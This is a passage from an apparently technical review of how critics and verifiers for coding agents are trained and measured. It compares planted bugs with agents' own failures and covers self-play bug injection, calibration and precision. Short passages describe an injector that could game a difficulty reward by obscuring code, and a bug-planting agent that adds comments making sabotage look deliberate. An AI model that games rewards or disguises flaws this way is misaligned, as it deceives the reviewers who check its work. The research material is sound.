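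*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, with 16,758 trajectories from seven models. A rule compares each failed trajectory with the reference patch to determine how far the agent got. The table gives results for SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and on PolyBench Verified, which also includes Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. The first figure in each pair is the share of failures in which the agent opened fewer than half of the reference files, and the second is the share in which it edited at least half of the reference functions.

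| Model | SWE-bench Verified: few files opened / functions edited | PolyBench Verified: few files opened / functions edited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7% / 68.1% | 18.8% / 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 9.1% / 66.8% | 28.0% / 21.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.7% / 37.6% | 61.4% / 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% / 45.5% | 99.2% / 0.0% |

The Python results support the idea well. But in the multilingual set, even GPT-5 usually failed before it edited the right functions, most often because it opened the right file without looking at the relevant code. The rule leaves out runs that ended before producing usable output. This mainly removes failures by weaker models, so the real gap between weak and strong models may be larger.

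Qwen3-Coder-480B generated CoderForge-Preview and Nebius's 2025 set. Its mix of Python failures is close to GPT-5's, so these newer collections may not overrepresent easy errors by much compared with GPT-5, though later models' failures may differ more. Overrepresentation is a much bigger concern for Nebius's 2024 set, where the agent usually never opened the files that needed changing.

Other 2026 results differ on how common loops are. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports that agents stuck in a loop of failed edits account for less than 4 percent of failures on its multilingual and Windows tasks, compared with 23.4 percent for GPT-4 in the original SWE-agent study. GPT-5.2 assigned the recent labels, which differed from human ones by up to 20 percent. But *Pairing Matters* (2026), which sorted 1,100 failed runs by lightweight agents, found that loops and exhausted budgets were still the largest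 group at 35.1 percent, so a critic for such agents will still see many easy failures. Wrong or incomplete fixes in a reference file came second at 32.9 percent.

Label noise may also explain some of the growing share of failures in the right place, and so some of the apparent shift towards subtle mistakes. A sound patch that a narrow test rejects will often edit the right function, so the rule counts it as an error of judgement. Stronger agents' failures include more of these sound patches.

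Function matching is uncertain too. Kim and colleagues found that, on 93.7 percent of the 350 tasks that at least two models solved, the successful patches changed exactly the same functions. This is hard to reconcile with Majgaonkar and colleagues' finding that most passing patches miss at least one reference function. The two studies probably identify functions differently, which is a good reason to trust the file-level results more.

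Kim and colleagues also sorted the 914 SWE-agent failures on Verified that had reached the right functions. In 39.7 percent, the agent seemed to undo or abandon its progress. Most of these agents had edited the right file at least three times but kept none of the edits, while 97 had written something close to the reference patch and later spoiled it. In five cases the earlier version was identical to the reference patch, and all five passed the full tests when the researchers submitted them. These attempts would make good training pairs for a critic, since the good and bad versions come from the same agent on the same task, and the later edit shows what went wrong.

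A critic meant to catch errors of judgement needs to see code outside the patch. In the Matplotlib case, the changes to the display code could look reasonable on their own, and the critic would have to read the saving code to see why they belong elsewhere. Its training examples should therefore include the surrounding repository, or tools for searching it, and a critique, which in this case would explain where the wrong value enters the saved file.

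Liu and colleagues gave a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet their list of failure types, with an explanation of each, and had it act as a reviewer, advising OpenHands during the task. Together they resolved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had failed to resolve alone. For one issue, the reviewer pointed out that a PostgreSQL program takes its security settings from environment variables, not from the command-line arguments the agent had planned to use.

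The comparison with a stronger agent working alone is less convincing. Liu and colleagues report that OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet resolved only 7 of the 108 issues. On the full benchmark, however, OpenHands resolved 70.4 percent of tasks with that model and 53.0 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer model must therefore have solved at least 87 of the 235 tasks the older one failed, which suggests it should have solved about 40 of the 108. The baseline may have run under tighter limits. Rerunning the original agent would probably also have solved some of the issues, so the 24 successes show that a reviewer with such a list can help, but not how much the list contributed.

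## How do agents' own mistakes differ from planted bugs?

The difference depends on how the bugs were planted and how the mistakes were found. A model told only to add a bug tends to change a single line, while people and models with better instructions can plant errors that an expert finds plausible. Agents' own mistakes can be more varied, but a dataset of them includes only those that a person or a test caught. Most of the evidence is about how well each kind of bug trains agents to repair code, so it is less informative about training critics.

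### Two sets of bugs in short answers

McAleese and colleagues tested OpenAI's critic on two sets of flawed code. The natural set consists of ChatGPT answers that got a low score from a rater who also described a clear problem. For the planted set, contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers asked the contractors to run a critic on the edited code and check that it missed each bug in at least one of three tries, but didn't strictly enforce this.

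The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. However, the natural set included only bugs that a rater had already noticed, while the contractors who planted bugs had looked for ones that a critic sometimes missed. The difference in difficulty may therefore come from how the researchers selected the bugs. The natural set leaves out flaws that nobody noticed, which could be just as hard to find as the planted ones.

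Contractors who didn't know the source of each critique preferred the critic's to a human reviewer's more than 80 percent of the time on the planted set and 63 percent of the time on the natural set. Most of the critic's training data contained planted bugs, which may explain part of the gap. But the human reviewers it was compared with also did better on the natural set.

Comparing the critic with ordinary ChatGPT avoids that problem. The critic's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones, and the researchers report that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Even so, the training carried over to natural flaws. The critic was more likely to find them, and less likely to make false claims, than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

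McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without planted bugs, using only people's comparisons of critiques on unedited answers. These critics did much worse on both sets, according to an automated evaluation in which GPT-4 replaced the human graders. The two kinds of training data differed in more than the origin of the bugs, so this result does not settle whether planting is better. Many unedited answers had no serious flaw, and the people comparing critiques had no description of a known bug to check them against, so they disagreed more often. The researchers suspect that this disagreement caused the poor results. Natural flaws with equally good descriptions might have worked as well as planted ones.

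In another experiment, they ran the critic on answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 percent of the supposedly flawless answers. A critic trained mostly on planted bugs can apparently find natural flaws that people have missed, though a confident critique may also have persuaded some reviewers.

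The results were worse on competition programming problems. The researchers paired a ChatGPT solution that passed the tests with one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. This experiment most resembles using failed repository attempts, because the tests supplied the labels and the model made its mistakes on hard problems. The researchers suspect the comparison was unfair to the critic, since they sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique of each.

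McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell edited code from unedited code, to check whether the planted bugs had recognisable traces. This was difficult for small models, but larger ones did better. The contractors who planted the bugs therefore left no obvious traces, but a large critic might still pick up subtle ones.

All of this code was short, with answers averaging fewer than 400 tokens. The critic had no other files to search, so it never had to discover, for example, that a function elsewhere in a project depends on behaviour that a patch changes.

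### Accidental bugs in whole repositories

Sonwane and colleagues made a similar comparison in real projects. They ran SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 on the 128 repositories that SWE-smith uses, with two sets of instructions. In BugInstruct, they told the agent to plant a bug that makes an existing test fail and that a developer could diagnose only with a debugger. In FeatAdd, they told the agent to add a feature of its choice, making related changes in at least two files without breaking anything. In both cases, they kept the changed code as a bug only if at least one existing test failed. A language model then wrote a bug report from the test output.

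They compared the results with bugs from SWE-smith and from R2E-Gym, which undoes changes that human developers made. The first three rows below give the share of bugs that each model could repair. The last row gives the SWE-bench Verified score of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, after extra training on successful repairs of each kind of bug.

| | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
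| **Repaired by Claude Sonnet 4** | 65.9% | 63.5% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| **Repaired by GPT-5** | 77.5% | 68.7% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| **Repaired by GPT-4o** | 29.4% | 32.8% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| **Files changed, on average** | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| **Qwen3-32B after extra training** | 50.5% | 50.7% | 49.9% | 51.9% |

The accidental bugs were by far the hardest for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. GPT-4o had more trouble with the bugs from BugInstruct, according to Sonwane and colleagues' figures, although they write that the accidental bugs were the hardest for all three models.

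The number of files changed in FeatAdd can overstate the size of the mistake, because the instructions require changes in different files and the count covers the whole feature, most of which may be sound. About half of the files are new, and about half of the added lines are documentation. The mistake itself could be a single line. Reference patches in SWE-bench Verified change 1.2 files on average, so a flaw that causes a real issue often needs only a small repair.

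To measure variety, the researchers had a language model sort all the bugs into ten types. FeatAdd bugs were spread most evenly across the types, and the researchers describe their distribution as similar to those of R2E-Gym and SWE-bench. SWE-smith bugs were mostly errors in logic and conditions. BugInstruct produced mainly two types, errors in stored state and errors in how the program copies or changes shared data. But the BugInstruct prompt gives examples of exactly these errors, such as global variables that affect later calls and lists that several objects share. The narrow range may therefore come from this one prompt, and a more varied list of examples might produce more varied bugs.

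The training benefit was small. Qwen3-32B scored 49.9 percent after training on 5,621 successful repairs of R2E-Gym and SWE-smith bugs. Training on another 1,200 or so repairs of FeatAdd bugs raised this by about 2 points, compared with less than 1 point for R2E-Gym or SWE-smith bugs and nothing for BugInstruct. The advantage over R2E-Gym is equivalent to six of the benchmark's 500 tasks. With a 14-billion-parameter model, adding the FeatAdd repairs lowered the score from 41.1 to 40.4 percent. On the 40 tasks that require changes to several files, the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly better after training on SWE-smith bugs than on FeatAdd bugs.

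Some of the accidental bugs may not be bugs. In one published example, the agent had apparently added a new module to Faker, a library that generates fake data for testing. An existing test failed because it compares the library's modules with a fixed list, and the bug report describes the unlisted module as an error. A reviewer might fairly ask the agent to update the list, but the only way to "repair" this bug without changing the test is to remove or hide the new module. In another example, from Pygments, which colours program code for display, the failing test prints a message that congratulates the developer on improving a colour scheme's contrast and asks them to run a script that updates the stored values.

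These are two of only nine published examples, so they can't show how common the problem is. But they suggest another reason agents repaired so few FeatAdd bugs. A task with an outdated test or a misleading report is hard to solve even when the code has no subtle flaw, just as narrow tests make some SWE-bench tasks nearly impossible.

It is also unclear how accidental the bugs are. When the tests still pass after a run, Sonwane and colleagues ask the model to keep changing the code until the tests fail. They describe this step for the pipeline as a whole, so it presumably applies to FeatAdd too. A bug that appears only after this request is closer to a planted bug than to a natural flaw. It would help to know how many FeatAdd bugs came from the first attempt.

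### Failed repairs as new bugs

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, combine planted bugs with natural flaws. They train one model in two roles, an injector that plants bugs and a solver that repairs them:

1. The injector explores a project, finds out how to run its tests, and plants a bug by deleting code or undoing past changes. It then removes or weakens some tests so that the remaining ones no longer reveal the bug.
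2. A program checks the result. For example, the bug must make some of the original tests fail, and every file that the injector changed must contribute to the failures.
3. The solver receives the buggy code and the tests that the injector removed, and tries to make everything pass.
4. If an attempt fails, the system leaves the failed patch in the code and gives the result to the solver as a new task. The researchers call this a higher-order bug.

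Suppose the injector deletes the part of the to-do program that reads short month names. The solver's replacement handles "Mar" correctly but confuses "Jun" with "Jul", and a test fails. The code in the next task contains this replacement. The original bug was an obvious gap, but the new one is plausible code with a mistake in it, much like the partial fixes agents leave behind on real issues. Wei and colleagues stopped after one such round because they expected further rounds to produce more bugs that overlap with existing ones.

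Not every higher-order bug contains a new mistake. As with failed attempts at SWE-smith tasks, the tests may fail only because the planted bug is still in place.

The full method improved the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. The model also stayed ahead of a version trained on issues and tests from people. Wei and colleagues found that training the model both to plant bugs and to fix them worked better than training it on either task alone. When simply asked for a bug, the injector made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from these. Deleting larger pieces of code worked better, and combining deletions with reversals of past changes worked best.

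Wei and colleagues argue that higher-order bugs, which come from failed repairs, resemble the bugs developers write by accident. That is plausible, but none of these comparisons removes the higher-order bugs, so it isn't clear how much they contribute, if anything.

A third comparison concerned the reward for difficult bugs. If the solver repairs a share s of its attempts at a valid bug, the injector earns

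1 − 1.8s, when s is between 0 and 1,

and −0.8 when the solver repairs the bug every time or never. With eight attempts, a bug that the solver repairs once earns about 0.78, while one that it repairs seven times earns about −0.58. In practice this feedback made almost no difference compared with a reward for any valid bug.

In theory, rewarding difficulty could also make planted bugs less natural. Wei and colleagues point out that a clever enough injector could hide a bug by making the whole project unreadable, or keep planting one type of bug in ever more obscure forms. An agent trying to do its task correctly has no reason to do either. The same concern applies less strongly to OpenAI's contractors, who chose their bugs partly by what a critic missed.

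### How plausible planted bugs can be

An agent with enough freedom can plant bugs that people take for ordinary mistakes. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent plant bugs in 222 projects that train machine-learning models. The agent had no fixed list of bug types and could change any stage, from loading the data to writing out the predictions. The researchers kept a set of changes only if it crashed the program or clearly worsened its results. For their benchmark, they also applied the changes one at a time to find which ones were responsible.

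A language model rated nearly half of the bugs 4 or 5 out of 5 for realism. A human expert judged 27 of 30 random bugs plausible in production code, though with a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 73 to 98 percent. Wu and colleagues describe some of the bugs as overt self-sabotage. The realistic ones were often questionable choices, such as throwing away too many of the negative examples in the training data, rather than clear errors. Code like this runs without errors and may look reasonable, but it gives worse results on the particular data.

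Agents repaired the most realistic bugs least often. If critics also detect these bugs least often, a critic tested mainly on crude planted bugs would look better than it is. To address this, a builder could first rate the bugs for realism, then report the critic's results separately for the realistic ones.

These ratings don't show that the bugs resemble natural flaws as a group, because each bug could be plausible on its own while the set contained far too many of one type. A stronger test would mix planted bugs with agents' accidental mistakes and ask reviewers to tell them apart. Reviewers might recognize some of the planted bugs by their comments. The agent often added a comment justifying its change, which makes a bug look more like a deliberate engineering decision. A critic trained on many such examples could learn to distrust any comment that defends an unusual choice.

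In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) had two models plant 8,808 bugs in competition programs because they considered natural errors more realistic but infeasible to collect at scale. One reason they give is that it is often unclear whether a model or a person wrote the code. Failed repository attempts largely avoid that uncertainty because the trajectory records every change the agent made.

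### Does better repair training mean better critics?

The repository studies described here measure how well agents repair bugs, which is a different task from criticism. A repair agent knows that the code contains a bug, usually has a report describing the symptoms, and can run tests. A critic first has to decide whether anything is wrong. A model could become much better at repair without becoming any better at recognizing correct code. Neither Sonwane and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues report how often their models would object to a correct patch.

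The self-play results also suggest that more realistic bugs are not always more useful for training. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that deleting large pieces of code produces bugs that are less natural than those in public projects, yet training that relied heavily on these bugs still beat training on human-written issues. Rebuilding missing code may be good practice for a repair agent because it requires understanding the rest of the project. These bugs seem much less useful for training a critic, which would learn to notice missing code but not a complete, tidy function that does the wrong thing.

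The small size of the differences is another reason for caution. Wei and colleagues put the usual uncertainty in comparing two models on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points (one standard error), which is as large as the entire gain from FeatAdd. Sonwane and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Their results are compatible with either a real advantage for accidental bugs or no advantage over the other types.

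FeatAdd is also limited as training data for critics because it keeps only accidental bugs that make an existing test fail. Every bug in the set is therefore a regression, at least according to the tests. No test checks the new feature itself, so the set doesn't record when an agent misunderstands its own plan or forgets a special case. Failed attempts at repository issues cover more kinds of mistakes, because their fail-to-pass tests also expose partial fixes and misread issues. Both sources leave out mistakes that no test catches.

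Planted bugs can supply some of the flaws that tests miss. OpenAI's contractors needed no failing test to locate a bug, since they knew what they had changed. Wu and colleagues found that some of their bugs were silent, meaning that they ruined the final predictions without lowering the score the agent could see. One such bug shifted the labels by one position, which left the visible score at 0.953 while the score on the hidden test data fell to 0.017. Every model they examined repaired silent bugs less often than visible ones.

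Planting bugs also lets researchers count the ones a critic misses. In a natural failure, the tests may reveal one flaw but not two others, so a critic that reports those two may appear to be wrong. Wu and colleagues used their list of planted bugs to show that an overall result can be high even when bugs remain. In projects with ten planted bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 92 percent of the original performance on average, but it repaired every bug in only 3 of 22 projects. A list of planted bugs may still be incomplete, because the code may have had other flaws before anyone edited it.

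None of the studies discussed here compares a critic trained on planted repository bugs with one trained on natural bugs at detecting natural flaws. OpenAI's critics trained without planted bugs come closest, but they reviewed short answers, and their training data had poorer labels as well as different bugs.

Sonwane and colleagues already have much of the material for such a comparison, since their two procedures use the same agent on the same projects. Researchers would first have to remove cases like the Faker module, where only the test is out of date, and then describe the flaws in both sets in equal detail. Feature additions that broke nothing could serve as sound examples after a careful check. The test set should consist of natural flaws that people have confirmed, including some that the projects' own tests miss, and enough sound patches to measure how often each critic raises a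 false alarm.

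## What do critics learn from failed attempts?

Critics trained on failed attempts learn to predict whether an attempt will pass the tests, and the better ones improve an agent's results by choosing among several of its attempts. They still miss many failures and reject some sound work, and part of their skill may come from recognising hard tasks rather than flawed code. It is much less clear whether they learn to explain what is wrong, because most researchers have checked only their pass-or-fail predictions.

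### Turning verdicts into scores

The simplest way to train a critic is to show a model a trajectory and train it to predict whether the attempt resolved the issue. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an early critic of this kind, which they call a verifier. They ran agents on the Python tasks in SWE-Gym and selected 1,318 trajectories that passed the tests and 1,318 that failed. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to answer "yes" for the passing trajectories and "no" for the failing ones.

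Training lowers a number called the loss. If the critic gives probability q to the correct answer, the loss for that trajectory is

loss = −ln q.

A critic's loss is 0.01 when it assigns 99 percent probability to the right answer and 4.6 when it assigns 99 percent to the wrong one. Because the loss depends only on the verdict, the critic may learn to separate passing attempts from failing ones by flaws in the patch, or by unrelated features such as the length of the run or the name of the project.

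Pan and colleagues used equal numbers of passing and failing attempts because a critic trained on an unbalanced set can get a lower loss without reading the attempts. If 90 percent of the examples passed, a critic that always predicted a 90 percent chance of passing would have an average loss of 0.33. With equal groups, the best constant prediction is 50 percent, which gives a loss of 0.69, so reading the attempts can reduce the loss by more.

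The trained critic scores an attempt by dividing the probability it gives to "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In best-of-k selection, an agent makes k attempts at a task and submits the one the critic scores highest. The best-of-k score is the share of tasks on which the submitted attempt passes. It cannot exceed pass@k, the share on which at least one of the k attempts passes.

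Pan and colleagues' agent resolved 20.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. When the critic chose among 16 attempts per task, the agent resolved 32.0 percent. A perfect critic would have raised this to 42.8 percent, so the critic achieved about half of the possible gain.

A critic trained on attempts from both the agent itself and stronger models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reached about 27 percent with eight attempts, but one trained only on the stronger models' attempts levelled off at around 22 percent. Zhang and colleagues later found faulty tests in SWE-Gym, so some of the failing examples were probably sound patches.

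### Four ways to measure a critic

Best-of-k looks only at the attempt with the highest score. Three other measures are useful when a critic has to judge every attempt.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts. Two pass the tests, and the critic scores them 0.9 and 0.4. The other two fail, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. If the critic flags everything below 0.5, it flags one failing attempt and one passing one.

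- **Recall** is the share of failing attempts that the critic flags, here one of two.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged attempts that really fail, also one of two.
- **AUC** (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen passing attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. In three of the four possible pairs the passing attempt scores higher, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5.

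Best-of-4 succeeds here because the highest-scoring attempt, at 0.9, passes. If the critic had given the higher-scoring failure 0.95 instead of 0.6, the agent would have submitted a failing patch. A single overrated failure can lead to the wrong selection even if the critic judges the other attempts well.

The reverse can happen too. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), a study of critics for coding agents, describes two early critics that improved best-of-k results by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but differed in AUC by 0.095. The researchers then used each critic's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The agent trained with the first critic improved steadily, while training with the second became unstable and eventually collapsed.

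The second critic was also poorly calibrated. When a critic is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the attempts it scores near 0.9 pass. Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping attempts with similar scores and averaging the gaps between each group's average score and its actual pass rate. This average, called the expected calibration error, was about three times as large for the second critic. Calibration matters when the score itself is the reward, but not when the score is only used to pick the highest-scoring attempt.

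Shum and colleagues compared their final critic, SWE-RM, with the older one by Pan and colleagues. Both critics chose among 32 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, made by two versions of Qwen3-Coder.

| | Older critic, attempts by Flash | SWE-RM, attempts by Flash | Older critic, attempts by Max | SWE-RM, attempts by Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | 0.776 | 0.783 | 0.752 | 0.768 |
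| **Calibration error** | 0.223 | 0.051 | 0.283 | 0.047 |
| **Single attempt** | 51.6% | 51.6% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| **Best of 32** | 51.2% | 62.0% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

The two critics have nearly the same AUC, yet SWE-RM adds 7 to 10 points and the older critic adds nothing. The way Shum and colleagues calculate AUC probably explains part of this. They pool all 16,000 attempts, so most pairs compare attempts at different tasks. Best-of-k requires a critic to distinguish between attempts at the same task, but a critic could have a high AUC just by giving high scores to every attempt at an easy task and low scores to every attempt at a hard one.

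The amount of training data probably matters as well. The older critic learned from 2,636 trajectories, and Shum and colleagues found that critics trained on fewer than 5,000 could choose worse patches as the number of attempts grew. Each extra attempt is another chance for a failing patch to receive a very high score. Results improved up to about 25,000 trajectories, beyond which selection hardly improved but calibration continued to.

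The critic must also be able to read the whole attempt. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, SWE-RM could score only 12.5 percent of the attempts, and best-of-32 selection was barely better than a single attempt. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, it could score 99.5 percent.

### How many failures should the training data contain?

Shum and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of passing to failing examples from 2:1 to 1:8. Overall, 2:1 worked best. The ratio had little effect on selection. For attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, best-of-32 results ranged from 69.4 to 71.8 percent, with the highest at 1:4. But calibration error rose from 0.121 at 2:1 to 0.541 at 1:8.

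A likely reason is that a critic trained mostly on failures learns to predict failure, so it gives every attempt a low score but still ranks the attempts in much the same order. Qwen3-Coder-Max passes 67 percent of the time, which happens to match the 2:1 ratio.

A builder who knows the pass rate where the critic will work can correct for this without retraining. Let τ be the share of passing examples in training and π the share in use. Then

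corrected odds = critic's odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [τ / (1 − τ)].

For example, a critic trained on one passing attempt for every eight failing ones might score an attempt 0.2, which is odds of 0.25. If two thirds of attempts pass in use, the correction multiplies the odds by 16, giving 4, or a probability of 0.8. This works only if passing and failing attempts in use each resemble their counterparts in training.

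Shum and colleagues also trained critics on attempts from one task source at a time. Attempts at SWE-rebench's real issues gave better results than attempts at SWE-smith's planted bugs. The best-of-32 scores were 61.2 versus 58.4 percent for the weaker agent and 71.8 versus 70.0 percent for the stronger one. This suggests that mistakes made on real issues are somewhat more useful for judging further attempts at real issues. It doesn't settle whether planted bugs make worse training data, because the agent's mistakes are natural flaws in both cases.

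According to the paper, the labels come from the fail-to-pass tests. If the researchers ran only those tests, a patch that fixed the issue but broke something else would be labeled a success, and the critic would learn to accept regressions.

Even so, SWE-RM's scores worked well as a reward. An agent trained on a combination of test results and these scores resolved 54.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8 percent when trained on test results alone. Training on the critic's scores alone brought faster improvement at first but less later on. On four other benchmarks, it did about as well as training on test results, with 33.0 percent against 33.3 percent on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, for example. A good critic can apparently replace tests in training, though SWE-RM first had to learn from attempts that had tests.

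### A critic that explains its verdict

*SWE-Critix* trains a critic that writes an analysis of the trajectory before giving its verdict. The training has two stages.

In the first, a teacher model, GPT-5.5, compares a passing and a failing trajectory for the same issue. For each trajectory, it writes a short account of what the agent did, the kinds of mistakes it made and the factors that led to the result. The researchers then rewrite these comparisons as analyses of a single trajectory, because the critic will receive only one at a time. They train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to imitate the 10,390 analyses and the verdicts that follow them.

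The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 109,000 further trajectories, which have test results but no analyses. The critic writes eight responses to each trajectory, and each response earns

+1 if its verdict matches the test verdict, and −1 otherwise.

The training objective also penalises the critic for moving too far from the model produced by the first stage. One pass through the data took about 533 hours on 128 processors, compared with 15 hours for the whole first stage.

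The researchers tested each version on 43,445 trajectories from issues held out of training. The table is calculated from their counts and includes, for comparison, a hypothetical critic that approves every trajectory.

| | Accuracy | Failing attempts flagged | Passing attempts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 57% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% | 75% |
| **After imitating the teacher** | 66% | 62% | 33% | 49% |
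| **After reinforcement learning** | 78% | 64% | 15% | 69% |
| **Approving everything** | 66% | 0% | 0% | None |

Before training, the model recognised 51 of the 14,704 failures. It approved nearly every attempt, and 9.6 percent of its answers didn't follow the required format, which helps explain why it did worse than it would have by approving every attempt.

After the first stage, the critic caught 62 percent of failures but raised many false alarms. Its accuracy was 66 percent, no better than approving everything, but accuracy is a poor measure here because two thirds of the attempts passed. A critic like this can still be useful. The second stage barely increased the number of failures caught, but it more than halved the false alarms, which accounts for most of the rise in accuracy to 78 percent.

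Results also differed by task source.

| | Accuracy | Approving everything | Failing attempts flagged | Passing attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R2E-Gym** | 62% | 68% | 52% | 33% |
| **SWE-rebench** | 78% | 65% | 77% | 21% |
| **SWE-smith** | 82% | 66% | 61% | 8% |

On R2E-Gym, the critic was less accurate than simply approving every attempt. The researchers suggest that it had too few R2E-Gym examples. The critic was most accurate on SWE-smith, but it caught a much larger share of the failures on SWE-rebench's real issues. Which result is better depends on whether a missed flaw or a false alarm does more harm.

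### Flawed code or hard tasks?

Some of this accuracy may have little to do with the code. About three quarters of the failures in CoderForge-Preview, the collection *SWE-Critix* used, come from tasks the agent never solved. A critic that flagged every attempt at those tasks and approved all the others would catch about 75 percent of failures with no false alarms, beating the trained critic on both measures without reading a patch.

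A critic can predict fairly well, though not exactly, which tasks are impossible for an agent, because long, vague issues may be harder and some projects are harder than others. The researchers split training and test data by issue rather than by project, so the critic's training data often included other attempts in the same repository. This matters most for SWE-smith, which has many tasks per repository.

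Both trajectories in each of the teacher's comparisons address the same issue, which should push the critic to judge the attempt itself rather than the difficulty of the task. The reinforcement learning data lack this control. They include all the remaining failures, most of them from tasks with no passing attempt, while the successes come from tasks the agent could solve. As a result, the tasks in the two groups differ in difficulty, even though the groups are equal in size.

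The researchers could check this with data they already have. Their training issues included 5,195 with both passing and failing attempts, so the test set should contain roughly 1,300 such issues. If the critic can still separate passing from failing attempts within those issues, it has learned something about the attempts, but if its accuracy falls to near chance, it has mostly learned which issues are hard.

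Recognising hard tasks is still useful for some purposes. For example, a company might send them to a person before an agent starts. But a developer deciding whether to merge a patch needs an assessment of the patch itself.

### How many alarms would be right?

The share of a critic's alarms that are right depends heavily on how many patches are flawed. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 patches and 100 are flawed. A critic with the final *SWE-Critix* rates would flag 64 of the flawed patches and 133 (about 15 percent) of the 900 sound ones. About a third of its 197 alarms would be right.

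In general, let b be the share of patches that are flawed, r the share of flawed patches that the critic flags, and f the share of sound patches that it flags. Then

precision = r·b / [r·b + f·(1 − b)].

The same critic gives very different results as the share of flawed patches changes.

| Flawed patches in 1,000 | Flawed patches flagged | Sound patches flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
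| 500 | 321 | 74 | 81% |
| 338 (the share in the test set) | 217 | 98 | 69% |
| 100 | 64 | 133 | 33% |
| 20 | 13 | 145 | 8% |

Even at 33 percent precision, the critic saves work. A reviewer who read 197 patches chosen at random would expect to find about 20 flawed ones, while the 197 that the critic flags contain 64. The other 803 patches include 36 flawed ones, so an unflagged patch has a 4.5 percent chance of being flawed, compared with 10 percent for a patch chosen at random. At 8 percent precision, developers would probably start to ignore the alarms.

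The rates r and f are also unlikely to stay fixed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested unchanged language-model judges on patches from 35 coding-agent submissions and found that the judges accepted more failed patches as the agents became more capable. The judges may have been right about some of these patches, since stronger agents' failures include more correct patches that were rejected by narrow tests. If the judges were wrong about the rest, a critic tested on one agent would catch fewer of a stronger agent's flaws.

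### Does the advice help an agent?

Another way to test a critique is to give it to the agent and see whether the next patch is better. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes small critics that advise larger coding agents on strategy. The critics first learned to imitate example critiques from Claude Opus 4.6, then to prefer better critiques to worse ones. Their advice raised the resolved rates of six agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 percent.

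Such an improvement does not prove that the critic identified the real problem. An agent may benefit just from stopping to reconsider, as SWE-agent seemed to do in the study by Cemri and colleagues. The training in *Steer, Don't Solve* also didn't consistently reduce the share of runs that got stuck in a loop or produced no patch, and the researchers don't settle why. Comparing the critic's advice with equally long advice about a different task would help show how much the content matters.

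In *ExecCritic* (2026), the critique is a test. One agent reads the issue and writes the test, and another revises its patch until the test passes or it gives up. Whether this helps depends on the quality of the test. The repair agent resolved 61.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified without this feedback and 65.3 percent with tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With tests written by an untrained Qwen model, it resolved only 57.3 percent, so bad tests made it spoil patches that would have passed.

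Training the test writer raised the share of its tests that were valid from 22.2 to 62.2 percent. Together with a trained repair agent, it resolved 72.6 percent of the tasks. That result reflects the training of both agents, so it does not measure what the critic learned. But a test has a clear advantage over a written critique, because a developer can run it to see whether the claimed fault exists.

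*SWE-Critix* groups *ExecCritic* with *SWE-Review*, another 2026 system for training code reviewers. Both judge the agent's final result and give more detailed feedback than a single score. The *SWE-Critix* critic also examines the steps the agent took to reach it.

### A reviewer that rejects too much

Training can also make a critic too strict. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that improves a coding agent and its reviewer together. Another agent repeatedly rewrites the prompts and code around the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, without retraining it, and the search keeps the versions that do well.

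The patches used to select reviewers came from DeepSWE, a benchmark separate from Together AI's training project of the same name. Each task supplied one passing and one failing patch, both written by models, so a reviewer gained nothing by recognising hard tasks. The failing patches were close to correct, passing 91 percent of the tests on average. Reviewers saw the task description and the patch and could read the repository, but not the tests or the reference solution.

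The search replaced its reviewer 11 times. The earlier reviewers accepted nearly everything, including more than 80 percent of failing patches. The final reviewer and an earlier one both judged 337 patches. The final reviewer accepted 19 percent of the failing patches, compared with 85 percent for the earlier one, but it also accepted fewer of the passing patches, 47 percent compared with 89 percent. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.64. The size of the drop in accepted failing patches is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 80 percentage points.

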